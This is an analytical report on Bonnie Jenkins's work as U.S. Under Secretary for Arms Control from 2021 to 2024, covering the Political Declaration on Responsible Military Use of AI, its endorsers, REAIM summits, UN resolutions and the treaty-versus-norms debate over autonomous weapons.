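# Bonnie Jenkins and U.S. Diplomacy on Military AI, 2021–2024

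## What was Jenkins's job, and why did she favour norms over treaties for military AI?

Bonnie Denise Jenkins is an American arms control lawyer and diplomat who served as Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security from July 22, 2021 to December 31, 2024. In February 2023 she launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of practices that the United States drafted and invited other states to join. The term "military AI" covers both software that schedules repairs and supplies and software that lets a weapon select and attack a target with no further human action. Many governments and campaigners wanted a treaty, at least for such weapons. Jenkins argued for norms, which are shared public expectations about how states behave that have no legal force.

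### The office and its limits

State Department staff call the office "T". It took its modern form in 1999, when the Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an independent body. Although Jenkins doubted that a treaty was the right tool for AI, she had made her career in treaties. She spent almost a decade at the agency as a legal adviser to American treaty negotiators, and worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty, among others. She wrote her 2005 doctoral thesis on why international instruments against nuclear proliferation succeed or fail, and before finishing it she also served as counsel on the 9/11 Commission. Under President Obama, she coordinated programmes that help other countries secure dangerous nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

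The Senate confirmed Jenkins by 52 votes to 48 on July 21, 2021. Her official biography, *Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins*, dates her service from July 22, but *Key Arms Control Officials Confirmed* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) puts her swearing-in on July 25. On July 28 she was in Geneva for talks with Russia on nuclear stability. The priorities she posted on Twitter at the time were the risk of nuclear war, Russian and Chinese nuclear expansion, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not AI.

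Jenkins oversaw three State Department bureaus. The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability handled arms control agreements and their verification, and its remit included AI, according to *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation worked to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Political-Military Affairs dealt with arms sales and served as the Department's main link to the Pentagon. From May 2023, Jenkins also led the Department's work on AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom.

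The State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, a description from her predecessor's time, gives the holder of Jenkins's job the lead across government on nonproliferation policy. But the Pentagon decides what weapons American forces build and how they use them, and it had moved first on AI. On a 2023 Aspen Security Forum panel with Jenkins, *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, former defense secretary Mark Esper recalled that he had issued five ethical principles for military AI in 2020. Jenkins could ask other countries to match American practice, but she could not rewrite it.

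T also had little influence within the State Department. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, describe an office that regional officials repeatedly sidelined and that presidents of both parties bypassed by giving major negotiations to special envoys. In fiscal year 2024, T had the smallest front office of any under secretary for policy, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger. Both men had served as deputy assistant secretaries in this field and were arguing for a stronger T, so they had reason to emphasise its weakness, but the staffing figures support their account.

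### Where states discuss military AI

The oldest relevant forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. States have discussed autonomous weapons under it in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, on disarmament and international security, decides by vote, so resolutions pass much more easily there, but they are not binding. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023 and cover military AI as a whole. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attention shifted more widely from autonomous weapons to military AI in general that same year.

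All of these rest on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. IHL applies to all weapons, so the dispute is over whether AI needs further rules, and of what kind.

### The argument of the Aspen essay

Jenkins made her fullest case for norms over treaties in *Revitalizing Arms Control*, a 2023 essay for the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum. She begins by noting that Russia had purported to suspend New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, and that China was on course for about 1,500 warheads by 2035 and would not explain why. She thought AI would also strain arms control, in ways that had little to do with either country.

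One difficulty is timing, because AI surprises even its developers and diplomacy is slow. States that hurry into an agreement risk getting "locked in" to an approach that fails to anticipate how militaries will use the technology. If they wait until they understand it, the systems will already be in service and it will be too late to shape them. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. Jenkins added that the AI militaries were then exploring looked more like logistics and personnel software than like chatbots prone to inventing facts. The dilemma still applies to such software if it changes faster than states can negotiate.

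Another difficulty is verification, or checking that the other side is keeping its word. AI is a general-purpose technology, and companies and open research communities do much of the work on it. A military application that starts from civilian code may lack the "fingerprints" by which inspectors recognise a weapon.

Limits on military AI are much harder to verify than limits on missiles. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a heavy vehicle. Satellites can count silos, and inspectors can visit a base and compare what they find with what the owner declared. Jenkins wrote in her essay that China denied the change in its forces but could not hide the expansion. If two states agreed that their drones would not attack without a human command, a drone that complied and one that did not might differ only in their software. An inspector would have to examine the code, which no military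 wants to show a rival, and understand what it does in conditions nobody has tested. Even a clean result would hold only until the next update, which the owner could install on the whole fleet after the inspector left.

Jenkins also worried about accidents. States might field poorly designed or inadequately tested systems, or give them to operators who did not understand the systems' limits, and the effects could extend to commanders' decisions. Traditional arms control deals mostly with numbers and arms races. Capping the number of systems does little to address unintended failures, so Jenkins wanted measures on responsible development and use.

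Jenkins argued for widening the definition of arms control to include non-binding commitments, codes of conduct, crisis hotlines and information exchanges as well as treaties. She also insisted that treaties still worked where they suited the problem. On July 7, 2023, the world had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpiles, thirty years after the adoption of the convention that required it.

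Her programme for AI followed from this diagnosis. The United States would be open about how it was adopting the technology and talk to others about it, to reduce uncertainty and give diplomacy more time. It would also try to use the new technologies for verification. The Department was sponsoring research on quantum sensing for future inspections, and wanted to see whether AI could help collect and analyse the data. Finally, the United States would promote norms while the technology was still maturing. The Political Declaration was the main example of this.

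### The anti-satellite precedent

Jenkins cited space as evidence that early norms can work. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired from the Earth's surface to destroy satellites in orbit. Washington asked other countries to make the same pledge and then took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. This took eight months, in which time treaty negotiators would hardly have had an agenda.

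The pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests shows that a norm can spread quickly, but it is a poor precedent for AI because compliance is much easier to check. The pledge rules out one act, and anyone with the right radar can detect a violation because a shattered satellite leaves a cloud of debris. Nobody outside a defence ministry can see whether the ministry tested its targeting software properly. The vote on the resolution also makes support for the norm look slightly stronger than it was. Jenkins told the Aspen Security Forum that 155 countries had "signed on", but a vote for a resolution is not a national pledge. China and Russia, which had both conducted such tests, were among the nine countries that voted against it.

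### What she said about verification in July 2023

At the Aspen panel on July 21, 2023, Jenkins said that AI could help a military make decisions and identify objects and targets, but she also warned of miscalculation and unintended consequences. The moderator, David Sanger of the *New York Times*, then asked how one would verify an agreement to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear use. "We're not there yet," she answered, and she gave this as one reason why treaties had limits. Her department was paying for work with outside groups on better methods of verification, some of it using AI.

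The other panellists also favoured norms, but for different reasons. Anja Manuel, director of the Aspen Strategy Group, thought America's lead in AI obliged it to be magnanimous and to start early. She recalled that the United States had proposed partial UN control of nuclear technology in 1946, but the first real nuclear arms control treaty came only in 1963. Esper supported guidelines but also wanted the United States to move faster, since whoever mastered AI first would dominate warfare for a time. He would judge any treaty first by whether it served American security, and then by whether anyone could verify it. His priorities also help in interpreting Jenkins's position. In public she gave verification as her reason, and it is a sound one, but a government that thinks it is ahead has other reasons to like rules it can revise.

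### The advisory board's study

In October 2022 Jenkins asked the International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the State Department, to study what AI would mean for arms control, nonproliferation and verification. The 68-page study came out on November 16, 2023. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board found that AI tools could improve early detection and deterrence of hostile nuclear weapons programmes. It also warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development".

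The finding on detection supports her hope of using AI for verification, and the warning supports her sense of urgency. Neither bears much on the choice between norms and treaties for military AI, because both concern how AI affects the control of other weapons, not the control of AI itself. The study also came out nine months after the launch of the Declaration, so it can't have been the published basis for that policy.

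### Does weak verification rule out a treaty?

It rules out a verified treaty for now, but not necessarily a binding one, and this leaves a gap in Jenkins's case. States can evidently make binding rules that they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, yet Jenkins said on the Aspen panel that the vast majority of countries keep it. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, again without inspectors, before such weapons had come into general use.

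An unverified treaty restrains only states that were already willing to comply. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years. Norms have the same limit. If nobody can tell whether a state has tested its software as it promised, the promise can't be checked in either a treaty or a political declaration, so verification can't be a reason to choose one over the other.

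The strength of Jenkins's argument against treaties can depend on how much a state gains by cheating. If one country gave up autonomous targeting and its rival secretly kept it, the honest country might lose a war. No prudent government would accept that limit without inspection, so her argument is strong against treaties of this sort. States have less to gain by skimping on operator training and software testing, because doing so endangers their own troops first. A binding rule on these practices would be less exposed to cheating, though perhaps also less necessary.

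The remaining reasons are timing and politics, which I think the essay understates. A U.S. treaty normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Jenkins herself had been confirmed with only 52 votes.

A political declaration needs no vote, and Washington could revise this one within nine months of launching it. Lock-in is a real but manageable problem with treaties. The CCW, for example, is a framework to which states add protocols as weapons change, including one that bans blinding lasers. Norms have the opposite weakness, since a later government can drop them as easily as an earlier one adopted them. Jenkins described arms control as a laborious process that starts with dialogue and eventually produces formal agreements, and she did not present norms as its final stage.

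Some later work is close to her position. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) stresses how hard it would be to verify international limits on AI and recommends that states manage the risk through limits they impose on themselves. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rebuilding the old treaty-based system is unlikely to work, while concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside traditional formats. Its argument is mainly political, however, since it starts from three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes, which better inspection technology would not settle.

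### After Jenkins

Jenkins moved to George Washington University on January 1, 2025 to teach arms control and nonproliferation, as the university announced in *Ambassador Bonnie Denise Jenkins Appointed Shapiro Visiting Professor of International Affairs* (2024). By that November she was again running Women of Color Advancing Peace, Security and Conflict Transformation, the nonprofit she started in 2017. Krahe (2025), in *Diplomacy in practice*, reports that she visited the University of Dayton and talked to students about disaster prevention and activism, but does not mention AI. No statement by her on military AI from after 2024 has been widely reported, and the essay and the panel of 2023 remain the best guide to her views.

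The State Department reorganized her old office, T, within months. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's plan merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Earlier secretaries had reshuffled them four times since the late 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. The new structure took effect in July 2025 and gave T five bureaus. T kept the merged bureau and Political-Military Affairs, and gained the existing bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement, as well as a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose subjects include AI. Schwartz and Wier welcomed the change as a way to fix the office's weakness, provided the Department paid for the staff.

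Thomas DiNanno took over on October 10, 2025, after a 51–47 Senate vote reported in ExecutiveGov's *Thomas DiNanno Confirmed as Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*. In his March 2026 Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, he tasked the Bureau of Emerging Threats with countering malicious uses of AI and imposing consequences on adversaries who engage in them. He also wants AI to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention soon, which is close to what Jenkins had hoped for. He is much stricter on arms control in general, and told the senators that an agreement must be verifiable and enforceable, and that without both "we are only pursuing the illusion of security". Jenkins had started from the same doubt about verification and concluded that the United States should begin with norms.

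## What did the Political Declaration ask of states, and who joined it?

Jenkins presented her norms to the first REAIM summit in The Hague on February 16, 2023. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she told the delegates, as Reuters (2023) reported. She called the American approach "responsible speed". According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law, she meant that a military seeking the benefits of AI must also behave safely and follow the law of war. The phrase implies that armed forces will adopt AI quickly and that the only open question is how carefully they will do it. Campaigners for a treaty also wanted to settle whether some weapons should exist.

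The summit, organised by the Netherlands and South Korea, issued its own document that day, the Call to Action, which is easy to confuse with the Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) addressed this general statement to companies and research institutions as well as states. The 57 governments that agreed to it promised more dialogue and invited states to write national strategies. China agreed to the Call but did not support the American Declaration. The organisers had not invited Russia.

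### The ten measures

The Declaration has two versions, a draft from February 2023 and a revision from that November. The revision contains ten measures, lettered A to J, and a short list of commitments. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped develop the text. Both men wrote openly to promote it, so their commentary is more useful for understanding American intentions than for identifying the text's weaknesses.

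The measures cover weapons, intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, payroll and software that helps choose whom to promote. The same wording has to apply to all of these uses, which may be why six of the ten measures include "appropriate" or "appropriately".

Measures A to C concern law and command. States should have their armed forces adopt and implement the list of measures (A). They should take steps, "such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI within international law, and consider how AI could help protect civilians (B). Steene and Jenks think training in the law of war or a system for reporting violations could also qualify as such steps. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", including weapons (C). The measures on law, care and training, rather than C, cover how troops then use those systems.

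Other measures concern the people who build and operate the systems. Relevant staff should take appropriate care (E). Anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking (G). States should also minimise unintended bias (D). This doesn't cover deliberate bias. A military might, for example, deliberately build a promotion tool that favours air defence specialists.

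The remaining measures are about engineering. A state's defence personnel should be able to audit the design methods, data sources and documentation (F). Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use (H) and be rigorously tested for that use throughout its life (I). H and I are linked because testers cannot reproduce the conditions of an unspecified use. If a system keeps learning in service, the state should make sure that the system's safety features do not degrade. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down (J). Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human controller could.

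Endorsing states also promise to carry out the measures, announce their support publicly, release "appropriate information" about implementation, keep talking to each other and encourage others to join.

### What changed between February and November

The February draft had twelve points, all listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The drafters removed one, on human control of nuclear weapons decisions, and moved another, on continued discussions, into the commitments. They kept the other ten but reworded most.

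| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | Adopt and implement the Declaration's own principles |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" | "Appropriate steps", and consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Omits that phrase |
| Audit | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
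| Training | Understand the system's capabilities and limits | Also reduce the risk of automation bias |
| Shutdown | Design systems so that operators can deactivate them | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
| Exports | Discuss how the practices apply to exports of military AI | No mention |

The additions on civilians and automation bias are improvements, but most of the other changes gave states more discretion. The clearest case is the shutdown clause, where a design requirement became one option among several. The new wording on audits also ruled out any reading that would let outsiders inspect the work, which Steene and Jenks confirm was the intention.

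They do not explain why the text changed, but the measure on bias suggests that allies had some influence. In February it called for "deliberate" steps, the word in the Pentagon's own ethical principles. By November the word was "proactive", as in NATO's principles, and Steene and Jenks credit allies and partners with a share in the work. The timing also suggests that Washington was trying to attract endorsements, since it had announced none for the February draft and had 32 by the start of November. Some of the changes may have had other causes.

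### A worked example

Suppose an endorsing state is buying software that scans drone video and marks vehicles it classifies as enemy armour, leaving an officer to decide whether to fire. Government lawyers would consider whether troops could use it lawfully, and a senior official would oversee the project until deployment. The ministry would define the job, perhaps as finding tracked vehicles in open country by day, and test the software in those conditions. Using it in a city at night would require new tests.

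Engineers would also look for gaps in the training images. If the images included few tractors, the software might mistake a tractor for a tank. The engineers would document their data and methods so that the ministry's auditors could trace such errors. Officers would learn which mistakes to expect. After each update, someone would check that performance had not slipped, and operators would be able to turn the software off.

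The Declaration provides for no outside inspectors, and the state decides what information is "appropriate" to release. It also sets no maximum error rate. If the software marked 1,000 vehicles a day and 95 percent of the marks were right, the officer would still see 50 wrong ones. The ministry could accept that error rate and still follow the Declaration.

The ministry could even remove the officer from the process. The Declaration places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that fired on the marked vehicles by itself could pass the same reviews and tests.

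Militaries already use software for this kind of work. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. The ten measures are a sensible checklist for a ministry with no policy of its own, and a ministry that followed them in good faith would probably catch the tractor problem before deployment.

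### The critics and the American answer

Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, attacked the February draft on launch day. He called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts to agree a treaty. The Arms Control Association's experts were milder in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), welcoming the draft as a positive signal but judging it too weak for the risks of autonomous weapons.

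American officials mostly replied that the Declaration was a beginning. In August 2023, one of them told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, that the Declaration would be a "launch pad for sustained dialogue". Steene and Jenks likewise call it a first step. Under the November text, endorsers promise to promote the measures "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, so a state can join and still argue for a treaty. Austria, which had joined Brazil and Chile in proposing treaty negotiations in 2018, was an early endorser.

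Austria's choice is evidence against Noor's charge that the Declaration was an attack on the treaty effort. His objection to the content still stands, because the Declaration prohibits no weapons. Governments opposed to a treaty could also still cite the Declaration as a reason not to negotiate one. But the United States already opposed a binding agreement, so the campaigners did not lose an American vote because of the Declaration.

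### Who joined

As of October 30, 2023, more than eight months after the declaration's launch, the United States had not announced any endorsers. Two days later, Vice President Harris announced 32. By mid-November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 46 states, including the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), from the Pentagon's news service, gave the total as 47.

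States joined the declaration more slowly after mid-November 2023. Jenkins counted 52 in a speech in Wellington on March 8, 2024, *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together*. By the end of a meeting in Maryland on March 19–20, 54 states had joined, including one that did so during the meeting. In October 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks put the total at almost 60, including the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. More than three quarters of those states had joined by mid-November 2023.

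The November 2023 list of endorsers was less diverse than the "diverse, cross-regional group" Jenkins described in Wellington. Of the 45 states, 28 were NATO members, and Norway and Poland were the only American allies in NATO missing from the list. NATO had adopted its own principles for military AI in 2021, very similar to the Pentagon's, so most of the early endorsers had already largely accepted the practices they were agreeing to. Four African states had joined (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco), but none from Latin America, where support for a treaty was strong.

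China, Russia, India and Israel had not joined the Declaration. The United States, Britain and France were the only nuclear-armed states to have done so. Common practices among allies have some value, particularly when their forces fight together, but the Declaration included no commitment from China or Russia that could help prevent accidents between rivals.

### The Maryland plenary

The endorsing states held their first plenary at the University of Maryland on March 19–20, 2024. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting, records 161 representatives from 60 countries attending in person or online. Some of those countries had not endorsed the Declaration. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary for arms control, deterrence and stability, gave the State Department's keynote on the first day, and Madeline Mortelmans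 gave the Pentagon's on the second.

South Korea, Ukraine, the Netherlands and other states described how they were turning the measures into national policy. Pentagon staff demonstrated a toolkit for responsible AI they had released the previous November. Participants repeatedly discussed bias, including how poor data could lead a system to misidentify noncombatants.

The states also had three working groups, on accountability, oversight and assurance (testing and other evidence that a system works as intended). The co-chairs presented plans for the coming year and invited every endorser to take part. These groups were probably the most promising part of the project. If experts from several militaries agreed on how to test a targeting tool, "appropriate and rigorous" would have a definite meaning, and a ministry would at least know if it fell short of that standard.

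### Seoul and the first UN resolution

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. The Carnegie Council (2024) noted that the non-binding Blueprint applied to all military uses of AI, from logistics and intelligence to decision-making. The Declaration was also non-binding and just as broad, but the Netherlands and South Korea led the summits and could invite states that might hesitate to sign an American text.

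The same two governments took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their resolution, 79/239, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and encourages states to address the opportunities and risks. The First Committee approved it 165 to 2, with North Korea and Russia voting against it, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it 159 to 2 on December 24, 2024, a week before Jenkins left office. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, and the United States voted for it.

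### American policy after Jenkins

The Trump administration reversed that vote within a year. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee on October 27, the United States described efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies as "counterproductive". It still praised AI for improving commanders' awareness, promised greater confidence in arms control agreements, and claimed to set the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI".

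On November 6 the committee approved a new version of the Dutch and Korean resolution by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The resolution called for a three-day exchange of views in 2026, with a summary for the next Assembly. In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation objected mainly that this modest programme might lead to "centralized control" over the technology and American forces.

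That objection does not apply to the Declaration, a voluntary text that the United States wrote and promoted outside the UN. The delegation welcomed talks with other countries on military AI outside the UN. But when it listed American achievements, it named the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles, but not the Declaration. Neither statement mentions the three working groups, and it is unclear whether they still meet.

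The next REAIM summit was held outside the UN, and the United States did not endorse its result either. Delegations from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4–5, 2026 to consider a non-binding document, Pathways to Action. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that 35 countries signed it on the final day. Delegates told her that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Both are plausible, since the document included sharing information on national oversight where security allowed.

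It was the first REAIM document that neither China nor the United States endorsed, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The text also did not include the permanent mechanism for dialogue that an expert commission set up under REAIM had recommended. The summit closed with no announcement of another summit.

Even so, most of the Political Declaration's early supporters endorsed the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) without the United States. Spain's Foreign Ministry listed 45 endorsers, 34 of which were among the 45 states that had joined the Political Declaration by mid-November 2023. The other 11 included nuclear-armed Pakistan, as well as Chile, Ecuador and Panama, which are from a region with no state among those 2023 supporters.

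The UN exchange took place in Geneva on June 15–17, 2026, and the United States did not attend. Participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but most agreed that more talks would be useful. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the First Committee adopted a third resolution on October 30 with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

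## What did the United States argue about autonomous weapons at the UN?

During Jenkins's term, the United States argued that existing law already governed autonomous weapons, and that states should spell out how it applied before anyone negotiated a treaty. States had begun discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in May 2014, almost nine years before the Political Declaration.

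Jenkins oversaw this policy, which fits her preference for norms, but other officials presented it and the delegations supplied its legal detail. Joshua Dorosin gave the American opening statement at the GGE session of May 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. Later that month Mallory Stewart told the Conference on Disarmament that AI could make the use of force more precise and so help protect civilians. In November another delegate, listed in the UN record as Ms. Storsve, explained the American vote in the First Committee. Jenkins's best-known remarks, at the first REAIM summit and in Aspen, were about military AI as a whole.

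### From a code of conduct to draft articles

In December 2021 the American delegation recommended a non-binding code of conduct. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing a set of Principles and Good Practices, which gathered points the GGE had already agreed on into one guide for states. A year later the same six countries and Poland submitted the Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems. The articles were meant to clarify what IHL already requires, despite their treaty-like name.

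At its May 2023 session, the GGE adopted only four sets of non-binding conclusions about complying with existing law. It did not adopt the Draft Articles or the rival proposals.

The United States explained the Draft Articles in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The articles have two tiers, a structure that many other states in the GGE also support. The first tier bans weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians or terrorise them, or to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm. They also must not design one whose attacks would fall outside the responsibility of its commanders and operators.

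The bans on targeting civilians and on excessive harm add little, because IHL already forbids such attacks. Because of the word "invariably", the ban on excessive harm would also allow a weapon that caused such harm in towns but worked acceptably at sea. The rule on responsibility is more useful, since it would prohibit a system that left no human answerable for what it struck.

The second tier regulates all other autonomous weapons. Commanders must aim at military objectives, hold back if they expect excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. These precautions might include moving the weapon's operating area away from civilians, issuing warnings, or monitoring the weapon as it works.

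The newest part of this tier covers soldiers who rely on software to choose targets. They must act in good faith, on the information available at the time, and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on how well the software is expected to perform, what the alternatives are, and how urgent the situation is.

Suppose a missile is seconds away from a ship. The crew has an automatic gun that works well against missiles and no slower method that would save them, so they can easily justify relying on it. Now suppose an air force wants to destroy some trucks parked near a town and has all afternoon. Even if its software is as reliable as the ship's, an analyst could look at the video first, and an attack that skipped this step would be much harder to justify.

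These conditions would help a military lawyer, but they set no minimum level of performance, and each state would apply them to itself.

### Human judgment or human control?

The Pentagon issued its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. With certain exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and watch for later changes in its data or surroundings that could make it hit unintended targets.

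The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon, the setting and the function.

Many campaigners want a different standard, "meaningful human control". The United States rejects the phrase in its submission, arguing that controlling a weapon is different from exercising judgment about using force. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike would be exercising "little, if any, judgment". The Phalanx gun on American warships engages incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. A person who decides to switch it on has used judgment, although he does not control each shot.

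The submission also cites an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. While in control, the system does what the pilot would have wanted.

The example of the reflexive operator shows that having a person press the button is not enough. It is less effective as an argument against *meaningful* control, since few people who use that phrase would call a reflex meaningful. The Phalanx is a better argument, because if control means approving every shot, the standard would rule out a defence that navies have used for decades. But if control includes deciding where the gun operates, for how long and against what, a ship's crew already has it, and the two standards are similar.

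The remaining dispute is over who sets the minimum level of human judgment. Under the directive, the Pentagon decides how much judgment is appropriate for its own weapons. A treaty could set limits for everyone on the targets, area or duration of an attack. The United States would apparently accept the word "control", since it accepted the 2023 report of the UN Group of Governmental Experts, which describes control as necessary for complying with international humanitarian law. But it interprets this as control that software can supply.

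### The case for a treaty

In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, demanded that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

The first of these bans follows from the law that the United States relies on. IHL requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot make that comparison. The Draft Articles would hold him responsible for relying on such a weapon, whereas Türk would ban it. A ban has the advantage of taking effect before anyone is hurt.

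The ban on targeting people rests more on morality. Someone who holds this view would object to a machine choosing to kill a soldier even if the machine never made a mistake. Egypt's delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that even if an algorithm could work out what is legal, "it can never determine what is ethical". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding instrument in August 2026, with a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

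Treaty supporters also worry about what happens when many armies have these weapons. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution warns of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Even a careful military has reason to fear other forces' careless use of autonomous weapons, which its own policy cannot prevent.

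In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban those that operate without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and it would regulate all others. The proposed treaty has the same two tiers as the Draft Articles. The main differences are that it would be binding and that human control would help determine which weapons were banned.

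Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Newsweek that only about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

### The American reply

The United States argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) places duties on states and people, not machines, so a weapon does not itself need to understand proportionality. The person who uses the weapon must comply with the law, and the state is responsible for what its forces do. The United States also expected accountability to improve, because an autonomous weapon can automatically keep a log for investigators. A log would help them establish what happened, but it would not settle who was at fault if the commander, the programmer and the testing team had each acted reasonably.

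The other main argument is humanitarian. The United States fears that a ban would hold back new "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that kill more civilians. Software that combines data from several sensors could identify targets more accurately. A weapon might strike a chosen point on a target instead of destroying all of it. If no crew is at risk, a commander can also wait, gather more information, and let civilians leave before firing.

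These benefits are plausible, and they are a good reason not to ban autonomous weapons in general. They are a weak argument against Türk's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is not precise. They are a stronger argument against his ban on targeting people, since a drone that attacked only armed fighters could well be safer for nearby families than artillery. But a fighter is much harder to recognise than a tank, particularly if he is wounded or trying to surrender. The benefits are also mostly forecasts of what a careful military could do with the technology.

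The United States argued that it was premature to conclude that autonomous weapons would cause conflicts to escalate, since responsible states had used some of them for many years without that result. Its main examples were defensive systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Experience with these systems provides little evidence about whether large numbers of cheap attack drones, which many treaty supporters now have in mind, would cause escalation.

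The United States left open the possibility of a future treaty. Storsve told the First Committee in November 2023 that "the time is not right" to negotiate one, and that states first had to clarify how IHL applies. At the same meeting, Russia opposed any binding instrument, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). The American position was more open in principle, but the GGE had by then been clarifying the law for years, and the United States set no date for finishing that work.

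### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

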